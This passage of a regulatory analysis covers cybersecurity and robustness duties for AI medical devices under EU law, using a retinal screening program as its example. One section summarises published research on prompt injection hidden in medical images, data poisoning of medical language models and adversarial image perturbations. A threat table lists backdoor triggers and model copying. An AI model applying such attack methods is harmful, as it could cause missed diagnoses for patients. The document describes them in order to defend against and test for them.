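| Confidentiality attacks | An intruder who copies patient data or the model | A user who deduces the same things from ordinary results |
| Model flaws | A flaw that a penetration tester happens to find | A false visual cue that the model learned in training |

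Most of the gaps arise because the guidance concentrates on people who enter a system without permission and on software that malfunctions when they do. An adversarial photograph can arrive through a valid account in a valid file, and the software processes it as designed. A fuzz test would not reveal the problem because nothing crashes.

The incident codes have a similar gap. MDCG lists a code for a "software security vulnerability", defined as software that failed to provide adequate authorisation, access control, protection and accountability. This definition poorly describes a model that misreads an altered photograph. Where no code fits, MDCG asks manufacturers to propose a new one.

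A weakness in a model is also harder to repair than a faulty login check, which a programmer can often correct in a few lines of code. Removing the weakness may require retraining, followed by new accuracy tests and possibly a new conformity assessment. The manufacturer therefore needs a temporary measure, such as sending all photographs from an affected clinic to a human reader.

The joint guidance on the two laws, MDCG's *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025), closes part of the gap. Its answer on cybersecurity tells manufacturers to secure AI-specific assets, such as training data sets and trained models, as well as ordinary IT infrastructure. It asks for measures against data and model poisoning, including during development, when the manufacturer is still collecting data. It also confirms that cybersecurity belongs in the risk management and quality management systems,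 so the notified body will check it.

However, the answer does not name adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks or model flaws, and it contains no tests or acceptance limits. A manufacturer that follows both MDCG documents would still have to design its own tests for these threats.

### Attacks that researchers have carried out

Published experiments show that some of these attacks work on medical AI, though most of the experiments tested models in a laboratory rather than devices in a clinic.

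Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, hid written instructions in medical images and showed the images to four general-purpose models that accept both pictures and text: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core. Across 594 attacks, all four were susceptible and could give harmful answers, such as overlooking a visible lesion. The researchers needed no access to the models' internals, and some of the instructions would be hard for people to notice in the images.

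The retinal program is largely immune to this attack because it was trained only to sort photographs into two groups and so does not follow written instructions. A device that used a general-purpose model to write a report on each photograph would be exposed, and more such products are likely. The four models date from 2024, so the manufacturer of such a device would have to repeat the test on the model it uses. Hidden instructions fit Article 15(5)'s description of inputs designed to cause a mistake, although the provision does not mention them.

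Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested how much false information it takes to corrupt a language model. They replaced a small part of a widely used collection of training text with medical misinformation and trained models on the result. Replacing 0.001% of the text was enough to make a model more likely to repeat medical errors. The corrupted models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks. A filter that compared the models' answers with a database of medical relationships caught about 92% of the harmful content.

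The percentage does not apply to the retinal program, because 0.001% of its 50,000 training photographs is half a photograph. The attack route also differs, because anyone can publish text on the internet, whereas the manufacturer knows which hospitals supplied its photographs. The benchmark result is more relevant. If an attacker had taught the program to clear any photograph with a particular mark, the test on 1,000 patients would still show 92% sensitivity, because none of the test photographs would contain the mark.

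Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, built separate classifiers to detect diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and melanoma in photographs of skin. All three performed well on ordinary images. When the researchers had full access to the models and made changes to the images too small for people to see, accuracy fell to zero on all three tasks.

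The disease and the kind of image are the same, but the researchers could inspect the model and feed it altered images directly. An attacker in practice would first have to obtain or imitate the model and then get the altered photograph onto the server. Finlayson and colleagues also tested attacks prepared on a substitute model, and these still did damage. They suggest that fraud is a plausible motive, since a diagnosis can decide whether somebody gets paid. In retinal screening, a dishonest clinic might want more referrals rather than fewer, and it would have a valid account.

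### Two standards, neither of them harmonised yet

The draft prEN 18282 is meant to support Article 15(5) directly. For each of the five threats, it has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling an attack. It also covers testing, including what the tester should assume an attacker knows, and the criteria for passing. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the manufacturer may use another and justify the choice in the technical documentation. The draft leaves out conventional IT security, so it would complement MDCG 2019-16.

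The draft standard *prEN 18282* went out for public enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the planned date (CEN project page, 2026). The comment period in Germany closed on 15 July (DIN, 2026). CEN plans to publish the standard on 12 January 2027. If CEN uses the accelerated procedure to skip the formal vote, CEN-CENELEC will address enquiry comments only in the next version, so the first version may keep faults that reviewers found.

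The standard will count as harmonised only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. For the quality management standard, EN 18286, citation came about four months after approval. CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates the approval to June 2026, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. A similar interval would make prEN 18282 usable by about May 2027, over a year before Article 15 applies to medical devices. Given the earlier delay, that date is not reliable enough for a manufacturer to plan around.

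IEC 81001-5-1, published in 2021, covers secure development of health software in general. MDCG listed it in 2019 as a project, then numbered 80001-5-1. The standard sets out much the same work as MDCG 2019-16, from security requirements to updates, but includes no specific tests for attacks on AI models.

The Commission has not yet harmonised IEC 81001-5-1 under the MDR. Neither *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/193* (January 2026) nor *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1231* (June 2026) names software security among its topics. The MDR list had 65 references after the June update, according to MedTech Europe's *New harmonised standards for Medical Devices and In Vitro Diagnostics Regulations* (2026). IEC 81001-5-1 is still good evidence of the "state of the art" that point 17.2 requires, and an assessor may well ask manufacturers that ignore it what they did instead.

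### A threat table for the retinal program

The manufacturer can cover both laws in one table. The table below lists the five threats in Article 15(5) and adds ordinary network tampering.

| Threat | Route to patient harm | Control | Evidence for the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering on the network | An intruder swaps two patients' photographs, and the diseased patient is cleared | Encrypted connection; check that each file is unchanged and from a known sender | Penetration test report, with fixes and retests |
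| Data poisoning | False labels teach the program to clear diseased eyes | Record the source of every photograph; have specialists relabel a random sample from each hospital | Source records; rate of disagreement by hospital |
| Model poisoning | A hidden mark makes the program clear any patient | Trusted supplier; verify the downloaded file; test for unexpected triggers | Component list, file checks and test results |
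| Adversarial examples | An altered photograph of a diseased eye is cleared | Restrict uploads; detect suspicious files; train the model to resist small changes | Sensitivity on altered photographs, with the assumed attacker described |
| Confidentiality attacks | A copied model helps an attacker prepare altered photographs | Limit the number of queries; return only the two results and no scores | Results of attempts to copy the model or identify training patients |
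| Model flaws | The program relies on a logo and misses disease | Crop the image borders; test which parts of the image affect the result | Results with and without logos and other marks |

The evidence on adversarial examples should include the program's sensitivity under attack. Suppose the program correctly referred 184 of 200 photographs of diseased eyes in its accuracy test, a sensitivity of 92%. Testers then alter those 184 photographs, within limits the manufacturer set beforehand, and the program still refers 166. Its sensitivity under attack is 83% (166 of 200). Whether that is acceptable depends on how hard the attack would be in practice. If testers needed a full copy of the model, strict limits on access may be enough. If they needed only a clinic's login, the manufacturer should improve the model or have specialists check more of the cleared photographs.

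Some risks in the table are more likely than others. Swapping two photographs requires no knowledge of AI, and an intruder who can do it has no reason to attempt anything more difficult. The manufacturer should therefore secure the connection first, and an assessor should be wary of a file that describes elaborate adversarial tests but no check on who sent each photograph.

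## The exclusion from the Cyber Resilience Act and the proposed exclusion from the AI Act

The EU's general cybersecurity law excludes medical devices, and the European Commission has proposed excluding them from most of the AI Act as well. In both cases, the main argument is that the device laws already deal with the risk.

The European Union's general law on product cybersecurity is the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). It covers "products with digital elements", roughly any hardware or software that can connect to another device or a network. Manufacturers must design these products securely, repair vulnerabilities throughout a support period and report certain attacks. The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of the others will apply from 11 December 2027.

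Article 2(2) of the Cyber Resilience Act excludes products to which the MDR (point a) or the IVDR (point b) applies. Recital 25 explains that both laws already require manufacturers to manage risks and set IT security measures, that both have procedures for checking compliance, and that manufacturers have had specific guidance since December 2019.

One weakness in this reasoning is that recital 25 does not say that the MDR gives "at least the same level of protection", the standard that other products' own rules must meet before the Commission can exempt them under recital 28. The reasoning also relies partly on MDCG 2019-16, which is not binding.

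The exclusion applies to every class of device, including self-certified class I software, which is usually outside Article 15 too. For such software, only the MDR's short security rules remain, and the manufacturer alone decides before sale whether it has met them.

### Which parts of the product are excluded

A manufacturer must apply the test to each product it sells. Suppose the maker of the retinal program also sells a small box that sends photographs from the camera to the program, and a phone app that reminds people to rest their eyes.

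| Part | Cyber Resilience Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal program | Excluded | The MDR applies to it |
| Connection box | Excluded | The MDR also applies to accessories made for a particular device |
| Manufacturer's server that runs the model | Excluded with the program | The program cannot work without it |
| Eye-rest app | Covered | It has no medical purpose |
| Commercial operating system on the server | Covered | Its developer sells it as a general product |

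The connection box is an accessory because its manufacturer intends it for use with this device. An ordinary router that the clinic buys for its whole network is not an accessory, so the Cyber Resilience Act covers it.

The exclusion also covers the retinal program's server, though this is less obvious. Recital 11 of the Cyber Resilience Act treats remote processing as part of a product if the manufacturer designed the software for it, or had it designed, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. If the manufacturer rents computing capacity from a cloud company, that company's service is outside the Act because it was not designed by or for the manufacturer. Directive (EU) 2022/2555 sets security duties for medium-sized and larger cloud providers. The manufacturer should check whether it is one itself, since recital 12 counts software offered as an online service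 as a cloud service.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers the eye-rest app even if it is free, provided the manufacturer uses it to make money from other services. A health-tracking wristband would face a stricter assessment, because the Act classes personal wearable health technology as "important". If the manufacturer advertised the app as a way to detect eye disease, the app would become a medical device and the Act would no longer cover it.

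The operating system's developer has to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, but the device built on the system stays excluded. Recital 34 suggests four checks on third-party components: look for the CE marking, review the history of security updates, search vulnerability databases and run extra tests. These checks are meant for manufacturers covered by the Act, but a device manufacturer could also use them to show that it follows the state of the art under the MDR. A free operating system that nobody monetises may have no CE marking, so the other three checks matter more.

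The boundary can create odd differences in reporting duties. Suppose the app and the retinal program share login code, and attackers exploit a flaw in it to read users' data. The manufacturer must report the attack on the app to the national computer security incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It does not have to report the attack on the retinal program under the MDR, because nobody's health was at risk, though data protection law may require a report to another authority.

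### The route to Article 15 that devices cannot use

The exclusion from the Cyber Resilience Act also means that manufacturers of AI medical devices cannot use compliance with that Act to show that they meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. Article 12 of the Act, as summarised in Recital 19 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows this for other high-risk AI systems. If the system and its manufacturer's processes meet the Act's essential requirements, the system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers those Article 15 requirements. In July 2026 the European Union added the same rule to the AI Act as Article 42(3), which applies only to systems that "fall within the scope" of the Cyber Resilience Act.

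A manufacturer of a connected toy with high-risk AI can therefore use one declaration for both laws, but the maker of the retinal program cannot, even if it voluntarily meets every requirement of the Cyber Resilience Act. It may put the test results in its technical file, but they create no legal presumption that it complies with Article 15.

The disadvantage to the device manufacturer is fairly small. The toy manufacturer's declaration has to cover Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, so the toy manufacturer still has to deal with poisoned training data and adversarial inputs. The shortcut does not cover accuracy or robustness. To use it, the toy manufacturer also has to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, which does not apply to the device manufacturer.

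A device manufacturer still has several ways to show that it meets Article 15(5). The most useful would be a harmonised standard, probably prEN 18282 once the Commission has cited it. If standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can adopt "common specifications", which have a similar legal effect.

Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk AI system is also presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it is certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme listed in the Official Journal, but only to the extent that the certificate covers those requirements. A certificate for the server's access controls, for example, would not show that the model resists altered photographs. The manufacturer should therefore confirm that a suitable scheme exists before relying on this route.

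Otherwise it has to rely on its own evidence, such as the threat table and the test of sensitivity under attack described earlier.

### Why devices are still in Section A

The exclusion from the AI Act is still a proposal. Medical Device Network reports that during negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament voted by a large majority on 26 March 2026 to move medical devices from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. Article 15 would then no longer apply to them directly. The industry association MedTech Europe reports that the Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep both sets of requirements, and that its position prevailed.

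Machinery did move to Section B, but the Commission must write the requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Recital 42 of the Digital Omnibus cites the "specific nature" of machinery to justify the different treatment, but this does not explain why the same argument would fail for medical devices.

Medical devices got three measures against duplication instead. The most powerful is Article 2(13), which allows the Commission to limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for particular AI systems. The Commission may do this only if the product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the duty in question, and the limit does not reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection.

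The Commission must adopt these limits by 2 August 2027 in delegated acts, which are rules it makes under powers granted by Parliament and the Council. Either institution can block a delegated act within three months and extend that period by another three. An act adopted on the last day might therefore not take effect until February 2028, six months before Article 15 applies.

For Article 15, the first condition favours limiting the accuracy requirement where the MDR already requires the same. It would be hard to justify limiting the requirements on feedback loops or the five AI-specific threats. Article 2(13) is therefore unlikely to exempt manufacturers from the adversarial tests.

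The second measure is a set of guidelines, due by 1 August 2027, on combining documentation, risk management and quality management under the two laws. The maker of the retinal program can use them to decide where to put its threat table, but guidelines cannot remove its duty to have one.

Third, the Commission must ask the European standards bodies "without undue delay" for standards that cover the AI Act and product laws together. With such a standard, one camera test could create a presumption of compliance with both laws. Recital 21 says that the joint standards should build on existing harmonised standards. Since Article 15 still has none, joint standards on its subjects are unlikely to be ready by August 2028.

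### The Commission's proposal of December 2025

The move to Section B is also part of a separate reform of the device laws, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), usually cited as COM(2025) 1023. The Commission argues that applying the device laws alongside the AI Act could create overlaps and stifle innovation. After the move, the retinal program would still be classified as a high-risk AI system, but Article 15 would not bind its manufacturer.

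The proposal gives the Commission more freedom than the Digital Omnibus gave it for machinery:

| | Machinery, law since July 2026 | Medical devices, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Must the Commission add AI requirements? | Yes | No, it "may" do so where needed |
| Link to Articles 8 to 15 | The new rules must reflect the relevant requirements | The Commission takes them into account |
| Deadline | In application by 2 August 2028 | None in recital 23 |

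Under the proposal, notified bodies that assess AI medical devices would still have to meet the AI Act's specific requirements for their staff and organisation. Assessors would therefore keep their AI expertise, but they might not have AI rules to apply.

The proposal adds cybersecurity duties. Device manufacturers do not report attacks unless health or safety is affected, which the Commission calls an "important cybersecurity gap". A new Article 87a of the MDR would require them to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to the national response teams and ENISA through Eudamed, the EU's device database. The maker of the retinal program would have to report the attack on its login code. Annex I would also mention cybersecurity explicitly, although the Commission's summary of this change does not mention attacks on AI models.

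Several other changes would affect AI medical devices:

- Some software would move to a lower risk class. Any program that ended up in class I, with no notified body involved, would no longer be high-risk under Article 6(1), whichever section of Annex I lists the MDR.
- Notified bodies would examine less technical documentation for class IIa and IIb devices, so fewer manufacturers would have an outsider read their robustness tests.
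- The deadline for reporting the less severe serious incidents would double to 30 days. In the earlier example of altered photographs, where a specialist found the disease in time, the manufacturer would have until 2 April instead of 18 March.
- Where appropriate, a manufacturer and its notified body would agree in advance on which changes it can make after certification. This could help manufacturers that retrain their models regularly.

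Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. Its version largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On the day of the vote, TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, criticised exemptions from the AI Act, which suggests that the committee kept the move to Section B in some form. The full Parliament has not voted yet, and the Council must also agree to the final text. The Council's resistance in the spring makes the outcome hard to predict.

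The European Economic and Social Committee (2026), an EU advisory body, welcomed the reform in April by 191 votes to none, with four abstentions. The vote covered the whole package, so it is poor evidence of support for the AI provision.

### Duplication or lost safeguards

Manufacturers' main complaint is duplication. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Its manufacturer already has to demonstrate clinical validity, monitor the product after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. MedTech Europe argues that a "separate conformity pathway" for the AI would repeat this work without adding a meaningful safety check. It makes the same argument about glucose monitors, where the risk from the AI cannot be separated from the risk from the device. In its view, Section B would keep the oversight and apply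 it more coherently.

The phrase "separate conformity pathway" overstates the problem, because the AI Act already makes its checks part of the MDR assessment and allows a single technical file. Recital 37 of the Digital Omnibus also describes the AI Act's requirements as complementing product law "without duplicating" it.

Industry's argument about capacity is stronger. In December 2025 there were 51 notified bodies for the MDR and 19 for the IVDR, and they need a further designation to assess AI. The transitional periods for older devices under the MDR end on 31 December 2027 or 31 December 2028, depending on the class, so many of these bodies will still be recertifying those devices when Article 15 starts to apply. Small and medium-sized companies, which make up about 90% of the industry, may find a delay hardest to cope with.

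There is less evidence on cost. The Commission estimates that its reform would save more than €3 billion a year, but this figure covers the whole package, and the Commission decided that an impact assessment was not necessary. The estimate therefore does not show what the move to Section B would save.

Critics of the move fear that patients would lose protection. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), written while Parliament was considering the same move in the Digital Omnibus, warns that AI medical devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose "meaningful high-risk obligations". The organisation, which campaigns on access to medicines and patient safety, does not think that copying the AI Act's requirements into the device laws would close the gap. TÜV-Verband adds that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. (Some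 of its members earn money from such checks, just as MedTech Europe's members pay for them.)

The table compares the two positions for Article 15 alone, on the assumption that devices move to Section B and the Commission adds no AI requirements to the MDR.

| Duty in Article 15 | Duplicate work saved | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate accuracy | Little, since one study already serves both laws | None |
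| Accuracy metrics in the instructions | Very little | Some, since the MDR is less explicit |
| Robustness in unfamiliar conditions | Little, since the same tests serve both laws | Some, since the MDR concentrates on faults |
| Control of feedback loops | None | The only specific rule |
| Resistance to the five AI-specific threats | Some, on ordinary IT security | The only binding rule that names them |

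Industry is right that Article 15 adds almost nothing on accuracy, so removing it would save the maker of the retinal program very little there. The maker would still need to run the test on 1,000 patients. The larger savings would come from skipping work that the MDR does not clearly require and that Article 15 therefore does not duplicate, such as attacking the model with altered photographs or checking the training data for false labels.

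Without Article 15(5), some notified bodies would probably still demand these tests, because the MDR requires software to follow the state of the art. MedTech Europe could argue that any competent notified body would. But a manufacturer that refused could point out that MDCG 2019-16 does not name the five threats, and the joint MDCG guidance on the two laws would need rewriting after the move.

Health Action International's warning is therefore justified for the Commission's original proposal. Its objection to copying the requirements into the device laws is less convincing for Article 15. If the MDR contained the same duties on feedback loops and AI-specific attacks, and the same notified bodies checked them, it would matter little to patients which law they were in. Parliament and the Council could ensure this by requiring the Commission to add these duties by a fixed date, as they did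 for machinery.

For now, manufacturers have to plan for both outcomes. If the reform takes effect before August 2028, Article 15 may never apply directly to medical devices. If it takes effect a few months later, a manufacturer that launches a retrained model in October 2028 would have to pass the combined assessment under rules that would soon change. Medical Device Network similarly reports that a "disorderly transition" is expected.

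The maker of the retinal program should therefore start with the evidence that is useful in either case, including the accuracy study, the camera tests, the security tests and the plan for monitoring after sale. The adversarial tests are also useful in either case, since an altered photograph can harm a patient whichever law applies. The maker can postpone paperwork that only the AI Act requires, but it should ask its notified body now how long an AI assessment would take, because it could lose a place in the queue if it waits for the reform.
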